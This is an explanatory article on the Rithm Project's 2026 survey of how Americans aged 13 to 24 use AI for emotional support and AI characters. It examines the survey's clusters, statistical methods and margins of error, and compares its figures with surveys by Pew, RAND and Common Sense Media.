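# The 2026 survey of young people's emotional relationships with AI

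## What was reported and which survey it was

In March 2026 the Rithm Project, an American nonprofit concerned with human connection, published *Youth, AI, and the Relationships That Shape Them*, a survey of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 across the United States. It examined how young people use AI and how that use fits in with their friendships and family lives. Some avoid AI or use it only for homework. Others tell it about breakups, quarrels and bad days, or talk to a program that plays a character. The researchers wanted to know the reasons for each kind of use, and in particular whether the person has anyone else to turn to.

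AccuTrain, a company that sells training to school staff, published a short item titled *Teens Turn to AI Believing It’s Less Risky than Opening up to People* in its newsletter on 23 November 2026. In the summary line, AccuTrain credits an article in The 74 and describes a new survey with "a detailed look at how young people are developing emotional relationships with AI", but does not name the survey.

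### From the newsletter back to the survey

In 2026 The 74, a nonprofit news site that covers American schools, wrote a story about the Rithm Project's survey. Stacker, a company that supplies articles to local newsrooms, then distributed the story. By August two television stations, KEYT in California and KRDO in Colorado, had it on their websites under the title *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*. Those copies are undated, but the story describes Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on the survey, as a "rising junior" at Cornell University, an American term for a student in the summer between the second and third years. The 74 therefore probably wrote it between May and early August.

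AccuTrain most likely meant this story. The 74 credits the researchers with "painting a detailed portrait of how young people use AI and why", which is close to AccuTrain's "detailed look". The story also opens with the kind of fear that AccuTrain's headline presents as a belief about risk. A high school student had told Alison Lee, who led the research, that nobody dances at prom any more because someone would film it and post it on Instagram, so people just take a picture and leave. Lee concluded that young people feel they lack permission to be themselves in front of one another, and that this is partly why they are drawn to AI.

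The match is still an inference from subject and wording, and other surveys are also candidates. A Gallup survey fits the timing better. Gault (2026) covered it in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* for the technology site 404 Media on 18 November, five days before AccuTrain's item, and the word "new" suits it better than a survey from March. A survey by the Knight Foundation and the polling company Ipsos contains the finding closest to AccuTrain's headline. *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026) notes that 48% of the high-school-age respondents who used chatbots felt freer speaking to them than to the people around them. However, that survey was about free expression, and feeling free to speak differs from the trust in Werdmuller's title. A third candidate is a survey of 1,340 people by the research company Surgo Health,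 reported in YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. It also covered ages 13 to 24, but the story focuses on mental health and on users who were often unhappy with the help they got.

The 74 certainly wrote about the Rithm survey, and AccuTrain's summary echoes that story's terms, which favours identifying this as the survey AccuTrain reported. A story in The 74 about one of the other surveys, with the same emphasis, would overturn that identification. The Rithm Project's figures would not change, but AccuTrain's headline would be based on a different survey.

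If the identification is right, the "new survey" was about eight months old when AccuTrain's readers heard of it. Morrison (2026) had already announced it in April, in *Youth, AI, and the Relationships that Shape Them from The Rithm Project*, to a New York City network of people who run after-school programmes.

"Teens" is also imprecise. The sample covers ages 13 to 24, so five of its twelve years of age are outside the teens, and respondents aged 18 and 19 are legally adults. One of the most telling quotations in The 74's story, about no longer wanting to burden people with the same complaint, comes from a 24-year-old man. Like AccuTrain, Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) uses the word too broadly. It says the survey found that 18% of "American teens" use AI for personal and relational support, but the 18% refers to the whole sample. That figure holds for teenagers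 only if people use AI in much the same way at 14 and at 23, which would be a rash assumption.

The story in The 74 gives no figure for how many young people consider AI less risky than people; the idea comes from Lee's interpretation and from what individual participants said. The story also reports that "virtually every survey respondent" described a crisis in a relationship that made them turn to AI. That cannot be true of the full sample, since the story says 28% rarely or never use AI and another 39% use it mainly as a practical tool. The statement may originally have been about the young people whom the team interviewed at length. No outside researcher comments on the findings. The four people quoted by name all contributed to the study: Lee and Michelle Culver wrote it, Rajesh consulted on it and Julia Freeland Fisher advised on it.

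### The Rithm Project

Culver founded the Rithm Project after a long career in education. According to XPRIZE's short biography, *Michelle Culver*, she began as a fifth-grade teacher in Compton, California, and later became an executive vice president of Teach For America, which recruits graduates to teach in low-income schools. There she oversaw 300 staff and a budget of $68 million. Lee, the project's chief research and development officer, has a doctorate in cognitive science in education and has worked on safety and responsible AI at Meta and Instagram, according to Cambiar's professional profile, *alison lee*. In *What we miss when we’re missing relationship data*, Freeland Fisher, director of education at the Clayton Christensen Institute, an American think tank, describes the research as led by Lee with Culver.

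Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, lists the Rithm Project among the groups it funds. The listing covers the organisation as a whole, so it does not show who paid for this survey.

Unlike a polling company, the Rithm Project has a cause. XPRIZE describes its purpose as stirring conversation and action to "rethread human connection in the age of AI", so the project has some reason to find that human connection is what matters. But not all of its results support an alarmed reading. More than half of respondents said they keep clear boundaries with AI, and the people who hardly use it were the most isolated group in the study.

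In *What Don't We Know?*, a newsletter post published about a month after the survey, the Rithm Project called the study a "snapshot" of present use that left the lasting effects open. For a follow-up, it consulted 37 people, including researchers, clinicians, educators and students, and drew up ten questions for future research. One is under what conditions AI use strengthens or displaces connection between people. The Rithm Project says it does not yet have the answer, so reading the survey as showing that AI is pulling teenagers away from their friends goes further than the organisation does.

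### Chatbots, companions and characters

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous quantities of text how to continue whatever text it receives in a fitting way. The developer then trains the model further to give helpful answers. Companies present these products mainly as general assistants for writing, studying, programming and looking things up.

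An AI companion is a chatbot that a company has built, or that a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika is a clear example of one built for this purpose. The user gives it a name and an appearance and talks to it as a friend or partner. General products are much harder to classify, and researchers classify them differently. Robb, in *AI Companions Presentation*, includes Meta AI, the assistant inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, which teenagers can message directly or through "characters". Robb was presenting research by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a study of American adults, counts anyone who has used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes as an "AI companion user", even if the model is ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. A student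 who asks ChatGPT how to make up with a roommate is a companion user by that standard, but would not be if the term covered only products like Replika.

The Rithm Project's survey used the term "AI character" instead of "AI companion." *Getting Closer*, Spark & Stitch Institute's detailed account of the study for parents, explains that the researchers learned early on that "AI companion" carried a stigma and that many young people rejected the idea of a synthetic relationship. In testing, "AI character" worked far better and covered more ways of talking to a personified AI. An AI character is a chatbot with a persona, meaning a personality and often a name or backstory that it keeps up through the conversation. It might be a character from a television series, an invented friend or a romantic partner.

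People who would be embarrassed to admit to having a companion may be willing to say that they talk to a character, so the broader term should make their answers more honest. But it can also include someone who just trades jokes with a fictional character and may feel no attachment to it. Spark & Stitch Institute describes the 15% of respondents in this group as people who talk to AI characters or personas, while The 74 at one point describes the same 15% as "in relationships with" them. The first description is safer, since talking to a character does not by itself amount to having a relationship with it.

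People can confide in a general chatbot as well as in a character or companion app. A general chatbot takes questions about both heartbreak and algebra, answers at once at any hour, and can take account of what the user said earlier in the conversation. The Rithm Project's report, according to The 74, points out that companies design even their productivity chatbots to be warm and reassuring, so homework help can grow into a substitute for talking to people. Rajesh said that people don't set out to rely on AI for emotional support. He described the usual path as gradual, with the chatbot helping first with an essay, then with an email or a reply to a text message, then with an awkward social situation, and before long with a breakup.

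That account is plausible, and Rajesh said his own use had grown without his noticing in a similar way, though with coursework. But it is an observation by someone close to the research, and a survey that questions people only once cannot track whether they move from getting help with essays to confiding in a chatbot. Some people confide from the start. One young woman's first question to a chatbot was whether not being asked to Homecoming, a school dance, meant she was unlovable.

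### The main result

The survey's central finding is that young people who use AI in the same way can differ widely in how much they depend on it, and that the difference has more to do with how safe they feel with other people than with how many people they know. Dependent use here means use that a person feels a growing urge to continue, or that replaces turning to people. According to Rajesh, in The 74, the number of friends someone has barely predicts it, and loneliness is only a slightly better predictor. The stronger predictors are feeling like a burden to others, unable to be one's real self, and without anyone to turn to. Only about a third of respondents fell into the two of the survey's four clusters that use AI for personal support or talk to AI characters, so the finding concerns a smaller group than AccuTrain's headline suggests. Spark & Stitch Institute also cautions that the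 finding is a correlation. Feeling like a burden may lead people to rely on a chatbot, but relying on a chatbot may also leave them less practised at asking friends for help, and it isn't possible to distinguish between these explanations with a survey taken at one moment.

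## How the survey was done and what it found

The survey grew out of interviews in December 2024, when Lee and her colleagues asked young people why they turned to AI and what they liked about it. The young people said that AI did not judge them and that it gave good advice without repercussions. Lee described the interviews in the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection*, a panel discussion at an education conference in Austin, Texas, on 9 March 2026. Culver told aiEDU Studios, a podcast about AI and education, that the project's first round of research covered 27 young people, probably meaning the same interviews. A group that small can supply reasons and vocabulary, but estimating percentages requires a much larger one, so the team wrote a questionnaire and gave it to 2,383 people in November 2025.

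### Who answered and what the team asked

Spark & Stitch Institute describes the sample as nationally representative, meaning it resembles all Americans aged 13 to 24 in characteristics such as age, sex, race and region. To get such a sample, a research company can draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. It can also take volunteers from an online panel, fill a quota for each group and then weight the answers so that under-represented people count for more. Volunteers are cheaper to find, but weighting corrects only for characteristics that the researchers have measured. People who sign up for web surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and region, so a panel of them would contain too few young people who never use AI.

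Neither Lee nor Spark & Stitch Institute explains how the Rithm Project found its respondents or weighted their answers. If the respondents were volunteers, the share who rarely or never use AI, reported as 28%, could well be too low. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey of 1,458 teenagers from the same autumn, is easier to judge because Pew names the panel, the exact dates and the margin of error.

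AI products have changed since November 2025. Culver told aiEDU Studios that Character.AI, a popular service for talking to AI characters, had just said it would restrict continuous chats for users under 18. That was in the autumn of 2025, close to the fieldwork, so teenagers may now use such characters less or use them elsewhere.

According to Lee, the team first asked respondents how many friends they had and how many adults they could turn to for help. It then asked how often they could "be real" with the people around them, how often they felt like a burden when they asked for help, and whether they knew how to ask and had anyone to ask. Spark & Stitch Institute says the survey also covered loneliness, isolation, belonging at school, online connections and social initiative.

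The team asked respondents what they used AI for and how they used it. It then asked about what Lee calls risky behaviour: whether they turned to AI before people when upset or alone, whether they felt an urge to use it more and more, and whether they had ever felt emotionally attached to it. The question about turning to AI before people measures displacement, and the question about urges covers part of dependent use. Groos, in *It's there when people aren't*, mentions one more question, about hiding AI use from others.

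Lee gave these paraphrases on stage, and small differences in wording could change the results. On a question about how often someone feels like a burden, the percentage will be much lower if the analyst counts only "always" than if they also count "sometimes."

The project's youth fellows, including Hannah Groos, helped frame the questions. Young people also helped interpret the answers, along with experts from several disciplines. Lee took the phrase "be real" directly from the interviews, and young people's reactions led the team to the term "AI character". That term includes casual play, so a separate question about emotional attachment is needed to identify the close relationships. Groos and Rajesh, two of the young people who worked on the study, both chose computing subjects at selective universities. They would notice phrasing that sounds wrong to a 20-year-old, but may be less good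 at judging how a 13-year-old would understand it.

Respondents who said they used AI to process emotions or get relationship advice could also describe in their own words what they had asked. Lee's team coded about 1,500 of these answers, which means giving each one a label so that similar answers could be counted together. It used AI to do the labelling. Three broad subjects stood out:

- working through strong feelings, often by venting;
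- handling a conflict, such as a fight with a father, and asking who was in the wrong;
- reading signals, for example whether eye contact from a girl meant that she was interested.

Many of the people who vented wrote that they came away clearer about their feelings or more ready to talk to others about them. AI can sort answers into categories quickly, but it can also misread slang or irony. Researchers usually check for such errors by having people label a sample of the answers by hand and measuring how often they agree with the AI. Lee did not mention doing this. The three subjects are plausible enough as a description, but exact shares for each would need that check.

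None of the questions Lee described asked respondents to compare the risk of confiding in AI with the risk of confiding in a person. AccuTrain's phrase "less risky" most closely matches the December 2024 interviews, which covered judgement and consequences. In the survey, Lee used "risky" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe turning to AI first, wanting more of it and growing attached to it. The headline has some indirect support, since respondents who felt unable to be real with people, or felt like a burden to them, reported more of this behaviour. But unless the questionnaire included a question that Lee didn't describe, the survey didn't measure how many young people believe AI is the less risky choice.

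### How a survey sorts people into groups

The team looked for people whose answers were similar across many questions, rather than reporting each answer separately as most polls do. This method is called cluster analysis. For example, suppose six students report how many days in the past week they used AI for homework and how many days they talked to it about their feelings.

| Student | Homework days | Feelings days |
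|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 7 | 1 |
| Cara | 5 | 2 |
| Dan | 4 | 5 |
| Eve | 5 | 6 |
| Finn | 3 | 7 |

Each student is a point on a graph, with homework days along one side and feelings days along the other. In a common method called k-means, the analyst first chooses the number of groups, here two. The computer then picks two starting centres, perhaps Ana and Cara, and assigns every student to the nearer centre. Ben joins Ana, while Dan, Eve and Finn join Cara.

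The computer then moves each centre to the average of its group. Ana and Ben average 6.5 homework days and 0.5 feelings days, and the other four average 4.25 and 5. Cara is now about 2.1 units from the first centre and 3.1 from the second, so she joins Ana and Ben. The averages become 6 and 1 for the first group, and 4 and 6 for the second. When the computer measures the distances again, nobody changes groups, so it stops. The analyst looks at the two groups and names them, for example "task users" and "confiders".

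A real survey has thousands of people and dozens of questions, but the procedure is the same. The analyst usually puts all the answers on a common scale first, since otherwise a question with answers from 0 to 100 would outweigh one with answers from 1 to 5. Another popular method, latent class analysis, estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group, which shows which cases are borderline. Someone with a 55% chance of being a task user and a 45% chance of being a confider is not a clear example of either, though a table of percentages will count that person entirely as one or the other.

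The analyst's decisions affect the outcome. Asking for three groups instead of two would have split the six students differently, and so would adding a question. Suppose the survey also asked whether students have somebody to talk to, and Dan and Eve always do but Finn never does. The three belong together on AI use alone, but the extra question sets Finn apart. Statistics that measure how much tighter the groups become with each one added can help in choosing the number of groups, but they often leave several reasonable answers. *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, another report on teenagers and young adults, identified eight "personas", from overall sceptics to contented daily users (Education Week, 2026). It used its own questions and respondents, so there is no reason to expect its groups to match the Rithm Project's. Still, finding eight groups in one report and four or nine in another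 is a reason not to treat any of them as natural kinds of young people.

Lee, Freeland Fisher and Spark & Stitch Institute all discuss the Rithm Project's groups without naming the method used to form them. Their descriptions suggest that the team first sorted respondents into four clusters by how they use AI, then divided each cluster by motives and social life to get nine portraits in all. For the first stage, the team may have used an algorithm like the one above or a simple rule, such as placing everyone who talks to AI characters in one cluster, whatever else they do.

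With either method, an impressive test result can be meaningless. If an analyst sorts Ana and Finn into different groups by how often they talk to AI about feelings, the groups will necessarily differ in how often they do so. Only differences on questions not used in the sorting are findings. The portraits may therefore tell us less than they seem to, because some of the contrasts between them may have been used to create them.

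### The four clusters and their portraits

| Cluster | Share | People, roughly | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI rarely or never | 28% | 667 | Conscious Abstainer, AI Non-Participant |
| Uses AI for information and tasks | 39% | 929 | Intentional Connector, Brave Face |
| Uses AI for personal and emotional support | 18% | 429 | Social Processor, Private Processor |
| Talks to AI characters or personas | 15% | 357 | the remaining three |

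The numbers of people were calculated by multiplying the percentages by 2,383, so the true counts could differ somewhat because of weighting. Each cluster describes a person's main pattern of use, and the clusters probably overlap. The support and character clusters together contain about 786 people, but Lee's team had around 1,500 written answers about emotions and relationships. Either many people gave more than one answer, or many people the team counted as task users also sometimes ask AI about their relationships.

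Conscious Abstainers make up 55% of the cluster that hardly uses AI, or about 15% of all respondents. They distrust AI or think it is harmful. The cluster includes people who have tried AI and turned away from it, such as an 18-year-old who told the researchers about cutting back after noticing that nothing learned with AI was sticking. LGBTQ+ respondents were two and a half times as likely as others to be in this group, according to Groos. The other 45%, about 13% of all respondents, are AI Non-Participants, who don't know how to use AI or don't see what it would do for them.

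The 74 attributes non-use mostly to ethics or lack of interest, which leaves out young people who do not know how to begin. The omission matters because the non-users were the most isolated cluster, with raised levels of loneliness, anxiety and sadness. Spark & Stitch Institute notes that this was especially true of the Non-Participants. The cluster's average combines young people who refuse to use AI on principle with those who lack access or know-how.

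**Intentional Connectors and Brave Faces.** The largest cluster uses AI often, for homework and research, and has the strongest social lives and well-being in the study. Freeland Fisher gives its size as 40% (a difference that rounding would explain) and reports that about half of its members are Intentional Connectors. They treat AI as a tool for getting things done and feel far more connected to other people than the rest of the cluster does. The rest are Brave Faces, who use AI in the same way but are more than twice as likely to feel that their problems make them a burden to others.

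Each portrait therefore covers roughly a fifth of respondents, or about 465 people. If the cluster looks healthiest overall even though half its members are less connected, the Intentional Connectors must be raising the average, and a Brave Face may be no better off than many people in the other clusters. A poll about AI use alone would have combined the two groups and given the impression that young people who use AI for schoolwork are doing well.

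Freeland Fisher still sees a danger for the Brave Faces. She writes that a boy in this group might do very well in a digital literacy course and still lose touch with his acquaintances and grow more reluctant to ask for help. This is a forecast, since the group mainly used AI for homework at the time of the survey, and the survey cannot show how many of its members will later confide in it. But feeling like a burden is common well outside the group that confides in AI, so the feeling alone does not lead people to confide in a chatbot.

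The survey divides the 18% who use AI for support into two portraits, **Social Processors** and **Private Processors**, and its central claim depends mostly on them. Young people in either group might type the same message after a fight with a friend. Social Processors say they never or rarely turn to AI more than to people when they are upset, and most of them always have someone to turn to in person. Private Processors are likely to choose AI over people. Only 7% of them always have someone to turn to, and they are more than twice as likely as Social Processors to feel an urge to use AI more and more.

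The 7% covers only those who answered "always", presumably the strongest answer on a scale, so the other 93% may include many who often or sometimes have somebody. This also helps reconcile The 74's report that both kinds of Processor have lots of friends with Freeland Fisher's description of the Private Processors as far less connected offline. A teenager can have many friends and still feel unable to bring them a problem at midnight, or the same problem for the fifth time. The 24-year-old in The 74's story had people to talk to, but he went back to AI after they tired of his complaint.

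"More than twice as likely" has a similar weakness because it gives only a ratio. It would be true if the urge affected 5% of Social Processors and 11% of Private Processors, or 30% and 65%. In the first case, few people would have the urge, even among Private Processors.

The meaning of the results also depends on which answers defined the two groups. If the team separated them by asking whether they turn to AI more than to people, as Spark & Stitch Institute's description suggests, then Private Processors use AI as a substitute by definition. The differences in having someone to turn to and in the urge to use AI more would be real findings, as long as neither question was used to sort the groups. The difference in the urge is more informative, because people who prefer AI to their friends would not necessarily feel a growing urge to use it. Some might talk to a chatbot about their troubles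 at a steady rate for years.

**The character cluster.** The first three clusters account for two portraits each, so the last three portraits should belong to the 15% who talk to AI characters. Spark & Stitch Institute and Freeland Fisher do not name these portraits. According to Spark & Stitch Institute, members of this cluster assign human roles to AI and show the most high-risk use of any cluster. The wish to turn to AI instead of people is far stronger in this cluster and the support cluster than among task users. But if this cluster resembles the others, its members differ widely. It could include both somebody who plays out scenes from a favourite series and somebody who has an AI boyfriend, and the team presumably created three portraits because it found differences that large.

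The team also held follow-up interviews with people from these groups. Interviews can show how someone came to prefer AI for certain problems, which tick-box questions cannot, but they can't confirm that a group's estimated size is right or that the person interviewed is typical of it, particularly when researchers choose quotations for being vivid.

### The 45% and the 53%

The 74 also reports that AI "is already reshaping" the real-life relationships of about 45% of young people, and that 53% say they set clear boundaries, using AI alongside human support rather than in place of it. It does not give the question behind either figure.

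The 45% figure must include fairly light involvement with AI, perhaps asking a chatbot to reword a text message to a friend. The support and character clusters add up to only 33% of respondents. Even if AI had affected the relationships of everyone in them, another 12% of respondents would have to come from those who mainly use AI for tasks or hardly use it at all.

"Reshaping" also implies change, but the team questioned each person only once. It may have asked respondents whether AI had changed their relationships, which would measure their own impression. Or it may have counted certain behaviours, such as turning to AI before people, as signs of change. The number would mean something different in each case. The change could also be for better or worse. Some of the people who vented to AI told the researchers that they were better prepared to talk to others afterwards, which would also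 count as reshaping.

The 74 reports the 53% as the share who say they set boundaries, while Spark & Stitch Institute describes it as the share "using AI relationally with intention and agency" across all the portraits. The second description cannot refer only to the people who confide in AI or talk to characters, because there are too few of them. It probably includes many task users, whose only boundary may be that they never wanted to discuss their feelings with a chatbot. They would then count as showing discernment just as much as people who wanted to and held back. The figure is good evidence against the idea that most young people have handed their emotional lives to AI, but weaker evidence that they are skilled at controlling a habit.

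The people AI has changed and the people who have kept it in check may overlap, even though the two percentages add up to 98. Nothing in either account indicates that they are separate groups. A Social Processor who gets advice from AI and then talks to a friend could belong to both.

### How precise the percentages are

Any sample differs somewhat from the population by chance. For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n is the number of people who answered. The margin is widest when p is one half, where it is 2.0 percentage points for all 2,383 respondents. A result of 50% would therefore suggest a true value between about 48% and 52%.

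The margin of error is larger within a cluster because there are fewer people in it. Among the roughly 357 people who talk to AI characters, it is 5.2 points. That margin applies to findings about the cluster's members, such as that half of them feel attached to an AI. The cluster's 15% share of the entire sample has a margin of only about 1.4 points, which gives a range of roughly 13.6% to 16.4%.

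Weighting widens all of these margins. If a sample has 70 girls and 30 boys but the population is half and half, each girl has to count as 0.71 of a person and each boy as 1.67. The result then depends heavily on the 30 boys, and a few unusual ones can cause a larger error. Those 100 answers provide only about as much information as 84 from a balanced sample.

Calculating the effect of weighting on the Rithm Project's survey would require its weights, but Pew Research Center's survey offers a realistic guide. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.6 points for Pew's 1,458 teenagers, but Pew reports 3.3. Most of the difference is probably due to weighting. The last column shows what the Rithm survey's margins would be if it lost precision to the same degree.

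| Group | People, roughly | Simple margin | With a loss like Pew's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 2,383 | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Task users | 929 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Non-users | 667 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Support users | 429 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Character users | 357 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| A portrait of 120 people | 120 | 8.9 | 11.5 |

The last row shows the case where the three character portraits are equal in size. If 40% of the people in one portrait said they felt lonely, the true figure could be anywhere from under 30% to over 50%. Comparisons between groups are even less precise, because both groups' estimates have sampling error. With weighting, a percentage near 50% would have to differ by about 9 points between support users and character users for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

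Sampling error can't plausibly explain the main difference between Private and Social Processors. Among Private Processors, 7% always have someone to turn to, compared with more than 50% of Social Processors. If Private Processors were half of the support cluster, there would be about 215 of them, and the 7% would be about 15 people, with a simple margin of error of 3.4 points. Smaller differences between portraits deserve more caution.

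The formula also assumes a random sample. It doesn't account for people who decline to take part, respondents who play down embarrassing habits, or borderline cases that are put in the wrong cluster. With a volunteer panel, those errors could easily exceed 2 points.

### One moment in time

The Rithm survey is cross-sectional, meaning that it questioned each person once, so it cannot show what causes what. A larger sample would shrink the margins of error but would not change this. Lee and Rajesh both use the word "predict" for the link between feeling like a burden and dependent use. In statistics, this means that knowing one answer improves a guess about the other, even if a person gave both in the same ten minutes in November 2025. On the panel in Austin, Lee went further and said that the inability to be vulnerable "really led to" attachment and displacement, which her data cannot establish.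 Reliance on AI may come first, or a third factor may contribute to both. Depression is one candidate, since it can make people feel like a burden and can also make a conversation with another person seem like too much effort.

Non-users are lonelier than young people who use AI for schoolwork, but this does not prove that AI reduces loneliness. Non-users are also the cluster with the lowest socioeconomic status, and growing up with little money may limit both a teenager's access to AI and their chances of joining in with friends. Analysts can compare users and non-users from similar households to separate these influences, but they can adjust only for what the questionnaire covered.

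If Rajesh is right that young people start by using AI for essays and end up talking to it about breakups, some of today's Brave Faces will become Private Processors. It is just as possible that people confide in AI during a bad year and stop when it ends, in which case many Private Processors would be in that group only temporarily. A single survey can't settle which is right, because the proportions could be the same either way. Comparing 14-year-olds with 23-year-olds wouldn't settle it either, because the older group had no chatbots of this kind when they were 14.

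To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over months or years and see which came first, the feeling of being a burden or the growing use of AI. Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon who sat on the panel with Lee, said that a traditional project takes six or seven years from idea to outcome, while AI products change from month to month. At that pace, a study that began when the Rithm Project did its first interviews would produce results in about 2031, and its younger participants might barely remember the chatbots it covered.

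## How common it is, and why surveys give different figures

In the Rithm Project's survey, 18% of respondents mainly used AI for personal support and another 15% talked to AI characters. In other surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of young people who turn to AI for company or support ranges from 12% to 72%. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, and the figures within one of these surveys span the whole range.

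### From 72% to 12% in a single survey

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. The study, for Common Sense Media, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 719 of them from a panel of randomly chosen households and the other 341 from a volunteer panel. The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points.

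Before answering, the teenagers read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The examples were Character.AI and Replika, though ChatGPT or Claude could also count if someone used them as companions. Homework helpers and assistants that just answer questions did not count.

The teenagers then said how often they interacted with AI companions. Of the 1,060, 72% had done so at least once, 52% did so at least a few times a month and 13% did so every day. Asked how they used or viewed companions, with several answers allowed, 33% chose at least one social use:

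- practising conversation (18%);
- emotional or mental health support (12%);
- role-play (12%);
- friendship (9%);
- romance or flirting (8%).

A teenager who once spent ten minutes arguing with a fictional villain on Character.AI counts toward the 72%, and probably toward the 33% because of the role-play, but not toward the 52% or the 12% who wanted support.

The 72% may also be too high. In the survey, 46% of the teenagers described AI companions as a tool or program, a description that fits ChatGPT better than a digital friend. In *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025), Robb said the figure was so high that he wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with the language models behind them. He thought that even an inflated figure would probably still mean "a lot of kids". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) said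 that the definition included ChatGPT and Claude, but anyone who read only the headline would have pictured something like Replika.

Common Sense Media campaigns on this subject. In its press release for the study, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), its founder James Steyer described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines", and the organisation backed a legal ban on companions for minors. The survey gives that description little support. Among teenagers who had used companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI. The 6% who spent more time with AI make up about 4% of all teenagers.

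### Support, advice and feelings

Pew Research Center used a different method but also arrived at 12%, the share of teenagers who had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Between 25 September and 9 October 2025, it asked 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 what they had ever used chatbots for. It found that 64% used chatbots at all and 16% had used them for casual conversation. Pew's question avoids having to define a companion, but a teenager still has to think of a conversation as emotional support to answer yes. Someone who asked ChatGPT how to reply to an ex might see that as help with a text message.

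RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, asked about moods instead. In February and March 2025, for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) asked 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 if they had ever turned to generative AI for help or advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The researchers found that 13.1% had, equivalent to about 5.4 million young people in the US. They worded the question so that a 12-year-old would understand it, but their label for the result, "mental health advice", is stronger than the question. A student who felt nervous about a driving test and asked for tips could truthfully say yes.

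*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2026) reported a second survey of 1,009 people in the same age range. In November 2025, 19.2% said they had used chatbots this way, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationwide.

Both RAND figures include young adults, who are more likely to say yes. In the first survey, the rate was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. They made up 37% of the weighted sample and the overall rate was 13.1%, so the rate among those aged 12 to 17 must have been about 8%. RAND's figure for minors in early 2025 was therefore lower than Pew's 12% in the autumn, even though RAND's overall figure was higher.

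The Rithm Project's sample goes up to age 24, which should raise its figures compared with surveys of teenagers. Its 18% is close to RAND's 19.2% from the same month, but the two figures measure different things. RAND counted anyone who had ever asked AI for help when in a low mood, while the Rithm Project counted people who used AI mainly for support. The Rithm Project also defined support more broadly, including relationship advice, which people may want without being sad, angry or nervous.

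### Turning a share of users into a share of everyone

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 37% of the 1,204 American children surveyed had used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", about three times Pew's 12%. The children were aged 9 to 17, and the survey ran from 18 to 26 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

However, the 37% refers only to children who use AI. To convert it into a share of all children, multiply it by the share who use AI, which was 86%. Out of 1,000 children:

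- 860 use AI and 140 do not;
- 37% of the 860, or about 318, have discussed feelings or personal problems with it;
- 318 out of 1,000 is 32%.

The percentage also depends on who counts as a user. The 86% counted as AI users include children whose only contact with AI is the summary at the top of a Google search, while 67% have used a chatbot. A headline could therefore describe the same 318 children as 32% of those surveyed, 37% of AI users or, if they all confided in a chatbot rather than another kind of AI, 47% of chatbot users.

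Pew's 12% of all teenagers is about 19% of the 64% who use chatbots. If one article gives a share of users and another gives a share of everyone, a reader may think the figures disagree more than they do.

Journalists sometimes confuse percentages of all teenagers with percentages of users. Robb and Mann found that 33% of all teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction, which is about 46% of those who had used companions, but Klein reported the figure as about a third of students who had used them. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake with Robb and Mann's finding that 33% of users had chosen to discuss something important with an AI companion instead of a person. That is about 24% of all teenagers, and most of those had done so only once or twice or occasionally.

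Changing the denominator lowers Common Sense Media's figure only from 37% to 32%, so it explains little of the gap with Pew. Adjusting for age widens the gap, because Common Sense Media included children as young as 9, who confide in AI less. Combining its results for ages 13 to 15 and 16 to 17 gives about 38% of all teenagers, compared with Pew's 12%. Growth in the five or six months between the surveys is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

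The wording and the choice of answers probably account for more of the difference. Asking AI about a quarrel over a borrowed jacket can count as "discussing your feelings or personal problems", while "emotional support" suggests that the person was in some need. Common Sense Media also asked *how often* children did this, with "less than once a month" as one possible answer. Someone who has done it twice may pick that answer but say no when asked whether they use AI for emotional support. In the census, 14% of AI users chose "less than once a month". Without them, the share of all children who discuss feelings or personal problems with AI falls from 32% to 20%.

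The share falls further with a stricter measure:

| Measure, ages 9 to 17 | Share of all children |
|---|---|
| Use any kind of AI | 86% |
| Have used a chatbot | 67% |
| Have ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
| Do so at least monthly | 20% |
| Do so at least weekly | 11% |
| Do so daily | 4% |
| Would take such a problem to a chatbot before anyone else | 5% |

For the last row, Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, and 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% AI. The share choosing AI rises to 14% among children who often feel lonely. This question comes closest to measuring whether AI is displacing other people, and the answers suggest that most children who have confided in AI still regard it as a second or third resort.

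### Signs of dependency

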